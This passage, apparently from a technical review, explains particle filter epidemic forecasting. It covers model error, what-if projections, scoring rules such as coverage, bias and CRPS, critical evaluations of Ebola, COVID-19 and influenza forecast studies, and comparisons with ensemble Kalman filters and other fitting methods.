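
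An error in the assumed generation time affects the case forecast less. The model uses the same generation time to convert observed growth into R_t and then R_t back into growth, so most of the error cancels. The effect on drift does not cancel, however, and if σ stays at 0.025, assuming a mean generation time of 5 days instead of 3.3 reduces the spread from drift at 21 days from 0.42 to 0.28. A forecaster who sets σ by judgement should therefore reconsider it whenever the assumed generation time changes.

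### Errors in the model itself

The five sources of spread do not include error in the model itself, because every particle follows the same equations.

New Zealand's first wave shows how large this error can be. The peak R_t of 6.8 mentioned earlier came from the simplest renewal model of Steyn and colleagues. Their second model separated people infected abroad from those infected locally and allowed for reporting noise. It estimated a peak of 1.7 (95% interval 1.2 to 2.4) from the same outbreak. The two models' intervals don't overlap, even though both include uncertainty about the fixed parameters. The estimates differ mainly because the first model attributed travellers' infections to local spread.

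The Saskatoon model of Li and colleagues allows only one variant at a time and assumes that protection from vaccines never wanes. To represent the Delta variant, the researchers raised the maximum transmission rate and lowered the vaccines' effectiveness by hand. A forecast made before that change contained no particle in which a second variant was gradually taking over. Reporting can also change abruptly. When New Zealand stopped requiring people with COVID-19 to isolate, on 14 August 2023, the share of infections that were reported fell sharply. Plank and colleagues warn that such a change would invalidate their hospital forecasts for some time.

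Forecasters can partly account for uncertainty about a model's assumptions by running several models with different assumptions and pooling their particles. The pooled interval still leaves out any source of uncertainty that none of the models includes. Comparing past forecasts with later counts is the only direct check on the total error, and it covers only the kinds of surprise that have already happened.

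### What-if projections

A forecast estimates what the agency will report, allowing for anything that may happen, including new restrictions. A what-if projection estimates what would happen if a particular change took place. The program can produce both from the same particles.

Li and colleagues ran two stylised examples for Saskatoon. In the first, they halved the contact rate during an outbreak in the first year, to roughly represent measures such as a mask mandate. In the second, they raised the vaccination rate by 50% during a later wave. Each day, they started a 14-day run from the latest particles, with the filter switched off, and compared it with the ordinary projection.

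Every run started from the state of the real epidemic, in which the change had not happened. A run from day 250 with halved contacts therefore does not include the effect of halving contacts in the run from day 249. The results show the effect of starting the measure on different days, but not how the epidemic would have developed under three months of halved contacts. Estimating that would require a single run over the whole period, with much greater uncertainty.

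The halving of transmission is also an assumption. The particles represent uncertainty about the epidemic, but not about whether a mask mandate would cut transmission by 50%, 20% or not at all. A more informative projection would give each particle a different effect, drawn from the range that studies of the measure support.

The runs with and without a measure should use the same particles and random steps. Suppose R_t is about 1 and the measure would cut it by 20%. After 14 days, infections would be about 57% lower than without the measure. Given the spread in transmission that the drifting rule produces, comparing each particle with its own copy gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 63% lower. Comparing unrelated particles widens the interval to between 82% lower and no reduction, because most of the difference between any two particles does not come from the measure.

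A wrong generation time causes much larger errors in a what-if projection than in a forecast, because its effect no longer cancels out. If contacts are halved in the epidemic growing at a rate of 0.10 a day, a mean generation time of 3.3 days implies that R_t drops from about 1.4 to 0.7 and that infections fall to about 22% of their starting level after two weeks. With a mean of 5 days, R_t drops from about 1.6 to 0.8 and infections fall only to about 56%. Both generation times fit the past growth equally well, so the forecaster should repeat the projection with several values even when the ordinary forecast hardly depends on them.

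## Tests of forecasts from one day to three weeks ahead

Researchers have checked particle filter forecasts against later counts for influenza, Ebola and COVID-19. The results are hard to compare because the studies measured error differently, and several included no test of whether a simpler forecast would have done as well.

### Coverage, bias and the continuous ranked probability score

Coverage is the share of later observations that fall inside a forecast's stated interval. A 90% interval should have coverage close to 90%. If coverage is much lower, the intervals are too narrow or in the wrong place, and if it is much higher, they are too wide. Good coverage doesn't guarantee a useful forecast. A forecaster could get exactly 90% coverage by giving an interval from zero to the whole population nine times out of ten and an impossible interval the tenth time.

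Bias measures whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low. If F(y) is the share of particles that predict the observed count y or fewer, then

bias = 1 − 2 × F(y)

Bias is −1 when every particle predicts too few cases, 1 when every particle predicts too many, and 0 when the count equals the median forecast. If five particles predict 80, 90, 100, 110 and 130 cases and the agency reports 112, four predictions are too low, so the bias is 1 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

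The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) takes account of both the accuracy of a forecast and its width:

CRPS = average of |X − y| − ½ × average of |X − X′|

Here X and X′ are the predictions of two particles drawn at random, and a lower score is better. In the example, the predictions miss the count by 17.2 cases on average, and two random draws differ by 19.2 on average, so the score is 17.2 − 9.6 = 7.6. If the particles had predicted 98, 99, 100, 101 and 102, the score would have been worse, at 11.2, because that narrower range misses the count. For a single-number forecast, the second term is zero and the CRPS equals the absolute error.

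Scores from raw counts depend mostly on the largest waves. Forecasting 1,200 cases when 1,000 occur scores 200, while forecasting 20 when 10 occur scores only 10, although the second forecast has a much larger relative error. Plank and colleagues therefore calculate the CRPS from the logarithm of the count plus one, adding one to allow for days without cases. The two scores are then 0.18 and 0.65. This also makes scores for cases and hospital admissions comparable, and e^CRPS − 1 is approximately the relative error, so a score of 0.25 corresponds to about 28%.

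A score means little without a baseline, which is a simple forecast for the same days. A skill score gives the proportion by which a forecast's CRPS is lower than the baseline's. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and negative for one worse than the baseline.

### Live forecasts and replays

A live forecast is the strictest test because nobody can adjust the model after seeing the outcome. In a replay, the researcher runs the model later, as if on an earlier date, and knowing how the epidemic turned out can influence choices such as the step size. The test is easier still if the replay uses corrected data instead of the data as they stood on that date, which include the missing reports and errors that a forecaster would have faced.

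| Epidemic | Type of test | Updates and particles | Horizon | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, Singapore, June–September 2009 | Live, then rerun with a revised model | Daily, 10,000 | 1 week | Absolute error of about 1 case per doctor per day by late July | None |
| Influenza, Manitoba, October 2009–January 2010 | Replay of the completed series | Daily, every three days or weekly, 10,000 | Rest of the epidemic | Much lower squared error with daily data | Same model without a filter |
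| Ebola, Western Area, August 2014–February 2015 | Replay at first, live from November | Weekly refit, 5,000 samples kept | Up to 10 weeks | No evidence of miscalibration up to 2 weeks | Three simpler models |
| COVID-19, Australia, May–October 2020 | Live, with replays of other versions | Weekly, 2,000 | 1–28 days | Better CRPS than the baseline up to 4 weeks ahead in Victoria | Distribution of all past counts |
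| COVID-19, Saskatoon, June 2020–July 2021 | Replay | Daily, 150,000 | 1 day, and averages over 7 and 14 days | Normalised errors of 0.71, 0.83 and 0.94 | None |
| COVID-19, New Zealand, October 2022–August 2023 | Replay of data as they stood | Weekly, 100,000 | 1–21 days | 90% intervals contained 89% of case counts 15–21 days ahead | None |

### Ebola forecasts against simple baselines

The most informative comparison with simple baselines comes from *Assessing the performance of real-time epidemic forecasts* (Funk, Camacho and colleagues, 2019), which evaluated weekly forecasts of the West African Ebola epidemic in Western Area, the part of Sierra Leone around Freetown. The study used a real outbreak, unlike the Ebola Forecasting Challenge, which used simulated ones. The transmission rate in the team's SEIR model followed a random walk on the log scale, and the team refitted the model every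 week with particle MCMC. The team began publishing forecasts on 28 November 2014, but the evaluation starts with 24 August, so the earlier forecasts were made retrospectively.

Calibration applies the idea of coverage to every possible interval at once. If forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of the later counts fall in the lowest tenth of the forecast distribution, another tenth in the next, and so on. Funk and colleagues tested for this even spread and treated a p-value of at least 0.1 as no evidence of miscalibration.

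They compared the SEIR model with three baselines. One was an autoregressive model, which predicts next week's count from this week's without any theory of transmission. Another assumed that the weekly count would stay the same, and the third was an SEIR model with a constant transmission rate. The table gives the average CRPS in cases per week, with the calibration p-value in brackets:

| Model | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 3 weeks ahead |
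|---|---|---|---|
| SEIR, changing rate | 31 (0.26) | 50 (0.14) | 81 (0.03) |
| Autoregressive | 31 (0.10) | 43 (0.03) | 53 (0.02) |
| No change in cases | 35 (below 0.01) | 48 (below 0.01) | 60 (below 0.01) |
| SEIR, constant rate | 97 (0.03) | 120 (below 0.01) | 160 (below 0.01) |

Letting the transmission rate change, rather than holding it constant, reduced the one-week score by about two thirds. But from two weeks ahead, even the assumption of no change scored slightly better than the SEIR model with a changing rate. At three weeks, the autoregressive model's score was about a third lower. These scores use raw counts, so they mostly reflect the weeks with many cases.

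Funk and colleagues recommend checking calibration first and comparing scores only among models that pass, because a statement such as "a 10% chance of more than 200 cases" is meaningful only if the forecast is calibrated. By that rule, the SEIR model with a changing rate is the best choice for forecasts one or two weeks ahead. However, the two-week test used only 23 forecasts, so it could easily miss a moderate error, and a p-value of 0.14 is not much better evidence of calibration than 0.03. The autoregressive forecast would have been the better guide for a hospital that needs the most likely number of patients in two or three weeks.

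The SEIR forecasts were also too high, with a bias of 0.13 at one week and 0.30 at three weeks. A bias of 0.30 means that the count later observed was, on average, at about the 35th percentile of the forecast. The estimated reproduction number fell from 2.9 in August to 0.3 in early February, and a model without a trend in transmission could not predict that decline. The random walk on the log scale added to the bias by allowing very high transmission rates.

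The version that Funk and colleagues published during the epidemic was miscalibrated at every horizon, with p-values of 0.02 at one and two weeks. Its forecasts included random variation in infection and reporting, which the best version left out. Removing these real sources of uncertainty surprisingly improved calibration rather than making the intervals too narrow, so the published intervals were probably too wide. The fitted transmission rate was already very uncertain, with a 90% interval in early November corresponding to reproduction numbers from 0.4 to 3.7.

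Funk and colleagues compared 16 versions of the forecast, so the best one may have done best partly by luck. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, however, because all four versions that left out randomness and started from the latest data were calibrated one week ahead. The ranking also changed little after the first weeks of the epidemic. The team could have switched to a better version while the forecasts were still in use if it had scored them during the epidemic.

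### Late data and a weak baseline in Australia

Moss, Price and colleagues (2023), in *Forecasting COVID-19 activity in Australia to support pandemic response*, evaluated weekly forecasts for the eight Australian states and territories. They adapted a seasonal influenza system, which they had run with public health agencies since 2015, and used a bootstrap filter with 2,000 particles. As in the Australian forecasts from early 2020, a separate model supplied each particle's path for the reproduction number. That model used behavioural surveys and mobility data as well as cases. The results therefore provide little evidence of how well a particle filter alone estimates a changing transmission rate.

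The baseline used the distribution of all daily counts so far as its forecast for each future day. In Victoria, which had 96% of the country's locally acquired cases during the study, the forecasts clearly beat this baseline up to four weeks ahead. In Queensland, they did so up to two weeks ahead. In the Northern Territory, where almost every day had no cases, the baseline was better at every horizon.

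This baseline was easy to beat in Victoria. The state's second wave peaked at about 450 locally acquired infections a day, far above anything in the earlier data, so the baseline assigned no probability to what happened. A forecast that repeated the previous week's counts would have been harder to beat, and the published comparison doesn't show whether the epidemic model would have beaten it.

Comparing versions of the model is more useful, because they all forecast the same days. One version kept the reproduction number at its current estimate throughout the forecast, while another moved it gradually towards a value estimated for the average person in the population. The second version gave better forecasts, even though it reduced transmission too quickly in Victoria. Many of the state's infections occurred in hospitals, aged care homes and other essential workplaces, where people could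 not reduce their contacts as much as the general population could. The forecasts for Victoria therefore tended to be too low.

The team also tested whether to use the most recent days, for which many cases had not yet been reported. One version used all days for which at least half of the eventual cases had probably been reported, and corrected for the missing ones. The other used only days that were at least 95% complete. Including the recent days improved the forecasts on average, but made them slightly worse for days with one to nine cases.

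This correction failed in the forecast of 8 July 2020. Counts appeared to fall between 25 and 30 June, even after the adjustment for late reports, so the forecast projected a decline. Cases were in fact still rising, and the later counts were above the 95% interval. Moss and colleagues suggest that the record number of cases had slowed testing, contact tracing or reporting, so the delays estimated from earlier weeks no longer applied. The forecast a week earlier had already shown that a large outbreak was likely, so officials would have been wrong to trust the sudden improvement without asking the people who collected the data.

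The same correction worked well on 5 August. The epidemic appeared to be declining in the raw counts, but cases stayed close to their peak for another two weeks. The forecast predicted this, and its 50% interval contained all the later counts.

The 95% intervals were often too wide to help with planning. The upper limit of the 22 July forecast was about 45,000 cases a day at the end of the four-week horizon, a hundred times the actual peak. A limit this high mainly reflects what exponential growth would do if nobody responded to it.

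The team also forecast when Victoria would meet the case thresholds for easing its lockdown. On 26 August, it estimated a 64% chance that the 14-day average would be at or below 50 cases a day by 13 September, the day the average first fell that low. The average reached 10 on 9 October. Three weeks earlier, the team had estimated only a 23% chance of reaching 10 by that date, but its estimate rose to 68% the following week. These probabilities are sensible, but they come from four thresholds during a single decline. A proper test would also need thresholds that the state failed to meet.

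### Coverage three weeks ahead in New Zealand

Plank and colleagues tested the renewal model described earlier with 43 weekly forecasts, from 2 October 2022 to 23 July 2023. At 15 to 21 days ahead, the 90% intervals contained 89% of daily case counts, 87% of hospital admissions and 85% of the daily numbers of patients in hospital. A single bad forecast can miss a whole week of counts, so the roughly 300 days provide at most about as much information as 43 independent observations. If the true coverage were 90%, the standard error with 43 observations would be about five percentage points, so all three results are compatible with well-calibrated intervals.

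With a smaller step size σ, coverage dropped to 71% for cases, 78% for admissions and 69% for patients in hospital. A larger σ made the intervals unnecessarily wide. If Plank and colleagues chose σ after seeing how it performed on these same weeks, the 89% would be somewhat better than a forecaster could expect in a new epidemic wave.

The average CRPS for cases three weeks ahead was about 0.25 on the log scale. A calibrated forecast with a normal distribution has an expected CRPS of 0.56 times its standard deviation, so this score corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.44. The rough formulas in the previous section gave standard deviations of 0.39 at 14 days and 0.60 at 21 days for a smaller epidemic with the same σ. The forecasts were therefore about as accurate as the model's assumptions implied. Forecasts one week ahead were more accurate.

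The largest error was in December 2022, when the forecasts overestimated the height of a wave. Plank and colleagues suggest that fewer people tested and reported results over the Christmas holidays, and wastewater data support this. Changes in contact during the holidays may also have reduced transmission. The forecasts also overestimated hospital admissions, though by less. A drop in testing would not reduce admissions, so it probably explains only part of the error. The rest would be a real slowdown in transmission, which a random walk without immunity or a holiday effect could not predict.

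Plank and colleagues cite forecasts for Melbourne's influenza seasons from 2010 to 2014 as another case where the peak was difficult to predict. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia’s pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 100,000 predictions of daily cases from several kinds of model between July 2020 and December 2022. The forecasts performed worst when the epidemic was changing quickly, for example around peaks. An average over many months therefore overstates how reliable forecasts are during these periods, when hospitals most need to know whether a wave is about to peak.

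Plank and colleagues compared the New Zealand forecasts with later data but not with a simple baseline, so it is unclear how much the epidemic model improved on, say, continuing the recent trend. The last forecast ended on 13 August 2023, one day before the end of compulsory isolation disrupted case reporting. The 89% coverage therefore applies only to a period in which reporting was fairly stable apart from the Christmas holidays.

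### From cases to hospital beds

The New Zealand forecasts convert cases into admissions using the share of cases in each ten-year age group that need hospital treatment. Plank and colleagues estimate how this share changes over time, and how the number of cases in each age group changes relative to the number among people aged 40 to 49. They fit both quantities with Gaussian processes, a statistical method that produces a range of smooth curves consistent with the data and extends them into the future.

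If r_i is the relative number of cases in age group i and h_i is the share admitted, the overall share admitted is

(r_1 × h_1 + r_2 × h_2 + …) / (r_1 + r_2 + …)

Hospital admissions depend on the ages of cases as well as their number. Suppose there are only two age groups, and 1% of the younger cases and 10% of the older cases go to hospital. If there are half as many older cases as younger ones, the overall share admitted is (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.10) / 1.5 = 4%. If there are only a quarter as many, the share drops to 2.8%, and admissions fall by 30% even if the total number of cases stays the same.

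For the age curves, the model uses the most recent 56 days of data, because age information arrives with the case reports. For the curves showing the share admitted, it leaves out the latest 21 days, as described earlier, and uses data up to 84 days old. A forecast 21 days ahead therefore requires extending these curves by 42 days.

To forecast occupied beds, the program gives each simulated patient a length of stay based on recent patients and the expected mix of ages. It starts from the number of patients in hospital on the forecast date, then adds admissions and subtracts discharges. The starting number comes from a daily survey of hospitals and needs no later correction.

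Three weeks ahead, the average CRPS was about 0.25 for both admissions and cases, and 0.17 for occupied beds. Bed numbers are probably easier to predict because they combine admissions from several days, which smooths out daily noise. The forecasts of admissions tended to be too high, especially at short horizons, while the forecasts of cases were close to unbiased. Plank and colleagues suggest that the model may overestimate the share of cases admitted. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would also make the bed forecasts too high, and those tended to be slightly low. The lengths of stay in the model may have been too short. The hospital survey may also have counted some people with COVID-19 who were in hospital for another reason, whom the model excludes.

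Plank and colleagues think that as fewer people report their tests, forecasters may have to predict hospital admissions directly from past admissions, although a new wave would then show up later.

### Forecasts updated every day

In Singapore in 2009, Ong and colleagues reran their particle filter every afternoon and posted the forecasts on a public website. The data came from 23 clinics, about 2% of the country's family doctors. By mid-July, the model correctly predicted a peak at the start of August, but it greatly overestimated the size of the epidemic. Forecasts made on other days missed the peak by up to a week, and Ong and colleagues warn that the correct date may have been luck. After the peak, the forecasts followed the decline closely.

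By the end of July, the average error over the following week was about one case of influenza-like illness per doctor per day, roughly a third of the observed weekly average of about three. The error is the average distance between the particles' predictions and the observed number, which is the first term of the CRPS. Because it omits the second term, it counts the whole spread of a forecast as error, even when that spread is justified, and makes the forecasts look somewhat worse than the CRPS would.

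The published results also differ from the forecasts that visitors to the website saw. The original model did not account for the day of the week, although many more patients came on Mondays than on Sundays, so its forecasts for the start of each week were poor. Ong and colleagues added a weekend effect in mid-July and a separate effect for every weekday in mid-August. The published evaluation uses the final version for the whole epidemic, so the live errors were probably larger, at least early on. The evaluation also did not compare the forecasts with a baseline. An obvious choice would have been to repeat the previous week's figure for each weekday, which would have accounted for the higher Monday numbers from the second week.

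In Saskatoon, Li and colleagues used 150,000 particles and made a new forecast for each day from about the beginning of June 2020 to the end of July 2021. Their measure was the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, divided by a factor that makes different kinds of data comparable. The results were as follows:

| Data | 1 day | 7 days | 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
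| Daily reported cases | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Total cases since the start | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Patients in intensive care | 1.15 | 1.18 | 1.24 |
| Other patients in hospital | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

The error for daily cases is only a third higher at 14 days than at one day, but the two errors are measured differently. The one-day forecast predicts a single day's count. For the longer forecasts, Li and colleagues compare the average prediction over the next 7 or 14 days with the average observed count. Averaging over seven days reduces daily noise by a factor of about 2.6 if the noise is independent from day to day. It also combines near and distant days, so the 14-day forecast looks only 7.5 days ahead on average. The error in a forecast for the 14th day alone would be larger.

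The total number of cases since the start of the epidemic looks easy to predict because most of them have already occurred. If a city has had 10,000 cases and will have 500 more, a 50% error in the forecast of new cases is only about a 2% error in the total. This row therefore gives almost no evidence of how well the model predicts transmission.

Li and colleagues report no baseline for the forecasts, and a normalised error has no natural standard for comparison. If the divisor is the average count, an error of 0.71 means 71% of a typical day's cases. If it is the standard deviation of the counts, a forecast that always gave the long-run average would score 1, so 0.94 would be hardly any better. In both cases, we would need a simple forecast for the same days to tell whether using 150,000 particles and eight data streams was worth the effort.

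The forecasts' 50% intervals were probably too wide, as expected from the low dispersion value of k = 5. They contained most of the observed values, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of accuracy, but calibrated 50% intervals would contain only about half.

### Whether daily data improve forecasts

Safarishahrbijari and colleagues ran their filter on the 2009 influenza epidemic in Manitoba with counts for every day, every three days or every week. They concluded that daily reports can make forecasts more accurate by orders of magnitude, and they recommended that health agencies invest in faster reporting.

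Their measure is the squared difference between each particle's prediction and the observed count, averaged over the particles and over all the remaining days. The table shows the results for forecasts made on day 35 with the smallest step size and the largest dispersion value. The last column shows the same model without a particle filter:

| Counts supplied | Error with the filter | Error without the filter |
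|---|---|---|
| Daily | 455 | 102 million |
| Every three days | 12,808 | 387 million |
| Weekly | 153,010 | 576 million |

With the filter, the error for weekly data is about 340 times the error for daily data. The error without the filter, shown in the last column, also rises, almost fourfold with three-day data and almost sixfold with weekly data. This is a problem because a model without a filter never uses the counts, so its forecasts cannot get worse when the counts arrive less often.

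One explanation is that the error measure depends on the interval. If the program compared totals for three days or a week instead of daily counts, a steady error of 10 cases a day would become an error of 30 or 70. The squared error would then be 9 or 49 times as large, even though the forecast was no worse. Safarishahrbijari and colleagues state that they combined only the data supplied to the filter and did not change how they calculated the error, but their results for the unfiltered model are hard to reconcile with that statement.

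Chance could also explain the increases. The initial contact rates range from 1 to 300 a day, so a few particles may produce enormous epidemics that would dominate an average of squared errors. The unfiltered errors might then differ greatly between runs. The observed increases of four and six times don't exactly match the factors of 9 and 49, so neither explanation is certain.

If the measure compares totals, a rough correction is to divide by 49. This reduces the advantage of daily over weekly data from a factor of about 340 to about 7 in squared error, or 2.6 in unsquared error. Dividing instead by the increase in the unfiltered model leaves a factor of about 60, or 8 in unsquared error. Daily data may have helped, but the size of the benefit can't be determined from this experiment.

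Theory also gives reason to doubt a very large gain from using daily counts. When an epidemic grows at a steady rate, most of the information about that rate comes from differences between weeks. If every day's count is equally precise, five weekly totals contain about 96% of the information about growth in the 35 daily counts. With only two weeks of data, the figure is about 75%. Losing a quarter of the information makes the estimate about 15% less precise, a difference far smaller than orders of magnitude.

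The main practical advantage of daily data is that they arrive sooner. Weekly totals can be up to six days old, which matters a great deal when transmission has just changed. The Manitoba test didn't measure this advantage because it made forecasts only on the last day of a week (days 35, 42, 49 and 56), when the weekly data were up to date.

Part of the difference may have come from the filter rather than the data. With weekly counts, the particles took random steps for seven days before the filter could remove any, and it had removed particles only five times by day 35. Because the particles started with such a wide range of contact rates, few of the 10,000 may have remained close to the truth. More particles or a narrower starting range might have made the weekly version much better.

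Daily counts don't guarantee an accurate forecast. In a later study from the same research group, Safarishahrbijari and Osgood used daily case counts from the same Manitoba epidemic in a model that also included fear of the disease. With case counts alone, the squared error on day 35 was 564,651, more than 1,000 times the earlier study's error with daily data and almost four times its error with weekly data. The two studies are not strictly comparable, because the later one used 1,000 particles instead of 10,000, let five parameters vary instead of two, and followed the epidemic for two more weeks. These choices evidently affected the result at least as much as the frequency of the data did.

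When Safarishahrbijari and Osgood added daily Google searches to the Manitoba model, the error on day 35 fell from 564,651 to 174. In Quebec, the same addition reduced it from 461,804 to 8,338. They conclude that search data can greatly improve predictions. The Manitoba figures probably exaggerate the benefit, because squaring the errors gives extreme predictions so much influence. The error was calculated from 700 sampled particles, and a single particle that overestimated cases by about 20,000 a day would be enough to produce an error of 564,651. The search data may have eliminated a few particles with runaway epidemics while hardly changing the typical forecast. The CRPS would be less sensitive to such particles because it does not square the distance between prediction and count.

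A fair test of daily data would score the daily and weekly versions on the same target, such as the total cases reported over the next seven days. It would make forecasts on every day of the week, so that the weekly version sometimes had to use old data, and repeat each run to measure the effect of chance.

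## Comparison with other forecasting methods

Ensemble Kalman filters, exact calculation on a grid and full refits with software such as EpiNow2 are other ways to fit an epidemic model. Statistical and machine-learning methods usually do not use an epidemic model. Several health agencies now average the forecasts of many teams.

| Method | Main assumption or limit | Work when a new count arrives |
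|---|---|---|
| Particle filter | Some particles are already close to the truth | One step for 10,000 or more simulations |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | Distributions are roughly normal, relationships roughly straight lines | One step for a few hundred simulations |
| Grid calculation (EpiFilter) | Only one or two hidden quantities | A few million multiplications |
| Full refit (EpiNow2) | Unknown quantities vary continuously | A new fit to the whole series |
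| Statistical or machine-learning model | Future counts follow patterns in past counts | Usually little, after training |
| Average of many models | The models make different errors | All the models' work combined |

### Moving simulations instead of copying them

As described earlier, an ensemble Kalman filter shifts every simulation, called a member, towards the new count. Let V be the variance of the members' predictions and r the variance of the reporting noise. The ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, a common version, moves the average prediction by

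K × (count − average prediction), with K = V / (V + r)

It then multiplies each member's distance from the average by √(1 − K).

In the earlier example with five particles, the agency reported 112 cases, and the predictions were 80, 90, 100, 110 and 130, with a mean of 102 and a variance of 370. If r is 100, K is 0.79, so the mean moves to 110 and each prediction's distance from the mean shrinks to 46% of its former size. The new predictions are 100, 104, 109, 114 and 123, which correspond to R values between 1.00 and 1.23. The particle filter gave nearly the same mean, but resampling left it with three distinct values of R. The ensemble filter still has five, and because it keeps its members distinct, a few hundred are often enough.

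The ensemble Kalman filter corrects hidden quantities, such as the number of susceptible people, by linear regression. If ensemble members that predict 10 more cases tend to have 200 fewer susceptible people, raising a member's prediction by 5 cases lowers its susceptible population by 100.

The members of an ensemble Kalman filter can also move outside the range they covered before. In the lockdown example with 9,000 infections a day, the bootstrap filter's estimate of R_t fell only to 1.37 on the first day because no particle had a lower value. An ensemble Kalman filter could reach the exact answer, about 0.96, on that same day.

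The normal approximation works badly when the data support two separate explanations, because it puts most of the probability between them. It can also produce a negative number of infections when cases are few. The rank histogram filter does not assume that the predicted count is normally distributed, but it still uses linear regression to correct the hidden quantities.

### An exact answer for one unknown

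EpiFilter, described in *Improved estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers at low case incidence* (Parag, 2021), stores a probability for each of about 2,000 values of R_t between 0.01 and 10. For each new day, it sums the probabilities of reaching each value from all of the previous day's values, then multiplies the sum by the Poisson probability of the new case count given that value. Each daily update takes about 4 million multiplications, which a laptop does in well under a second. Because EpiFilter uses no simulations, it gives the same result on every run.

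The amount of computation rises steeply with more unknowns. A second hidden quantity with its own 2,000 values would make 4 million combinations, and a direct calculation would need 16 trillion multiplications a day. EpiFilter therefore treats reported cases as if they were infections, with no reporting delay and a known generation time. Its answer is exact for that simplified model, apart from error due to the grid spacing. A particle filter gives an approximate answer but can use a model that includes the delays.

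### Refitting with EpiNow2

EpiNow2 is a package for the statistical language R that fits a renewal model with reporting delays and weekday effects. It usually represents R_t as a smooth random curve and estimates the whole curve together with the other unknowns. It does this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a form of MCMC that uses the slope of the probability surface to find distant values that are still plausible. This method is efficient when there are hundreds of related unknowns, such as one R_t for each day.

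Gradient-based sampling handles revised counts easily, like any method that refits the model. But gradients exist only for quantities that vary continuously, so the method cannot directly sample whole numbers of infections. This limitation hardly matters with 1,000 infections a day. When only three people are infected, however, the forecast depends heavily on the chance that none of them infects anyone else, which a particle filter can simulate directly.

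### Six filters in 115 American cities

The most extensive comparison of filters on the same epidemic model is the 2014 study by Yang and colleagues. They used a model in which immunity wears off and transmission depends on humidity, and applied it to seven influenza seasons between 2003 and 2012, excluding the two affected by the 2009 pandemic. The data were weekly Google Flu Trends estimates for 115 cities, which are based on internet searches, multiplied by the share of the region's laboratory samples that contained influenza.

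The particle methods used 10,000 particles, and the ensemble filters used 300 members. *Improved Discrimination of Influenza Forecast Accuracy Using Consecutive Predictions* describes the operational use of four of the six filters with these same numbers. It explains that particle methods need the larger number to cover the possible combinations of hidden quantities and parameters.

The table shows the average error when each method reproduced the completed seasons, in influenza cases per 100,000 patient visits:

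| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Basic particle filter | 155 |
| Iterated filtering | 254 |
| Particle MCMC | 245 |
| Ensemble Kalman filter | 126 |
| Ensemble adjustment Kalman filter | 113 |
| Rank histogram filter | 118 |

The ensemble filters fitted past data best, and the basic particle filter was much closer to them than to the other two particle methods. The main reason is that the basic particle filter and the ensemble filters revised the model's parameters every week, so they could adapt when a second virus strain caused another wave. Particle MCMC held the parameters fixed for the season, and iterated filtering barely changed them in its final pass. In Arizona in 2010–11, when two strains caused separate waves, particle MCMC and iterated filtering produced a single peak between the two. The basic particle filter and the rank histogram filter followed the two waves most closely.

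According to the study's discussion, the ensemble Kalman filter had a smaller error than the ensemble adjustment Kalman filter, but in the study's results the adjustment filter had the smaller error, both overall and in every season.

The methods ranked differently on forecasts. Yang and colleagues used each method to predict the week in which influenza would peak and counted a prediction as correct if it was within one week of the actual peak. When the predicted peak was one to four weeks ahead, the three particle methods were right 57% of the time and the ensemble filters 49%. When the predicted peak was two to six weeks in the past, the ensemble filters were right 69% of the time and the particle methods 60%. A hospital that doesn't know the peak has passed might keep preparing for a wave that is already receding.

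The 57% includes particle MCMC as well as the basic particle filter. For peaks one week before or after the forecast date, particle MCMC was right 70% of the time, against 47% for the other five methods, so it probably accounts for part of the particle methods' lead. But it also had one of the worst fits to past seasons. Holding the constants fixed may have kept it from fitting noise, which would improve its forecasts while worsening its fit.

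The 565,500 forecasts provide much less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because cities in the same season share virus strains and weather. The test was also retrospective, and Google had calibrated its search model to official data after the event. Most importantly, predicting a peak week from weekly data is a different task from predicting daily counts with a randomly changing β_t. An eight-point difference in peak timing is therefore weak evidence for choosing a filter for daily surveillance.

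Whichever method was used, the predicted peak week was correct more often when more particles or ensemble members agreed on it. For the particle methods, this agreement was a better guide to accuracy than the variance, which a few outlying simulations could inflate.

### Ensemble filters after a sudden rise

Ensemble filters can also lose variety. Each update pulls the members together, and if the model gives the transmission rate no random steps, they eventually become so similar that new counts hardly change them. Inflation counters this by spreading the members out again. The inflation factor can be fixed, or it can be adaptive, increasing when the predictions miss by more than their estimated uncertainty would explain. For example, if the noise has a variance of 100 and the predictions have a variance of 400, the average squared miss should be 500. An average of 900 would suggest that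 the variance of the predictions should double to 800.

Wunrow, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Data assimilation for estimating time-varying reproduction numbers*, tested these versions on 47,871 simulated scenarios in which transmission rose abruptly and caused a second wave. They estimated β_t multiplied by the mean infectious period, which equals R_t when everyone is susceptible. The smoother in the table also used counts from the following 10 days:

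| Method | Error in the estimate up to the start of the second wave | Error up to its end | CRPS for cases up to its end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inflation | 0.27 | 1.17 | 186 |
| Fixed inflation | 0.31 | 0.53 | 93 |
| Adaptive inflation | 0.36 | 0.39 | 35 |
| Smoother with adaptive inflation | 0.11 | 0.19 | 62 |

Adaptive inflation greatly reduced the error after the rise, but the filter that used it was the least accurate of the three before the rise. The extra spread that inflation adds works like a larger step size σ in a particle filter.

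The smoother gave the best estimates of transmission, but its CRPS for cases was worse than the adaptive filter's. In the study's text, this CRPS comparison is reversed. The scores compare the observed epidemic with simulations based on the estimated rates, so they measure fit rather than forecast accuracy.

Wunrow and colleagues also fitted cases in Manhattan during the Omicron wave, this time including EpiEstim and EpiFilter. The smoother's intervals for cases were close to perfectly calibrated, while the adaptive filter's were slightly too wide and EpiEstim's slightly too narrow. EpiFilter's were far too narrow. Its 97.5% intervals contained less than 80% of the counts, even though the researchers had searched for the settings with the best coverage. An exact calculation like EpiFilter's can still give badly calibrated intervals if its model leaves out real sources of noise.

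Wunrow and colleagues didn't test a particle filter. They suggest that the ensemble adjustment filter is more practical in real time because it needs less computation and adds no resampling noise. That is plausible for large outbreaks, but they acknowledge that a direct comparison would be valuable.

### The Ebola Forecasting Challenge

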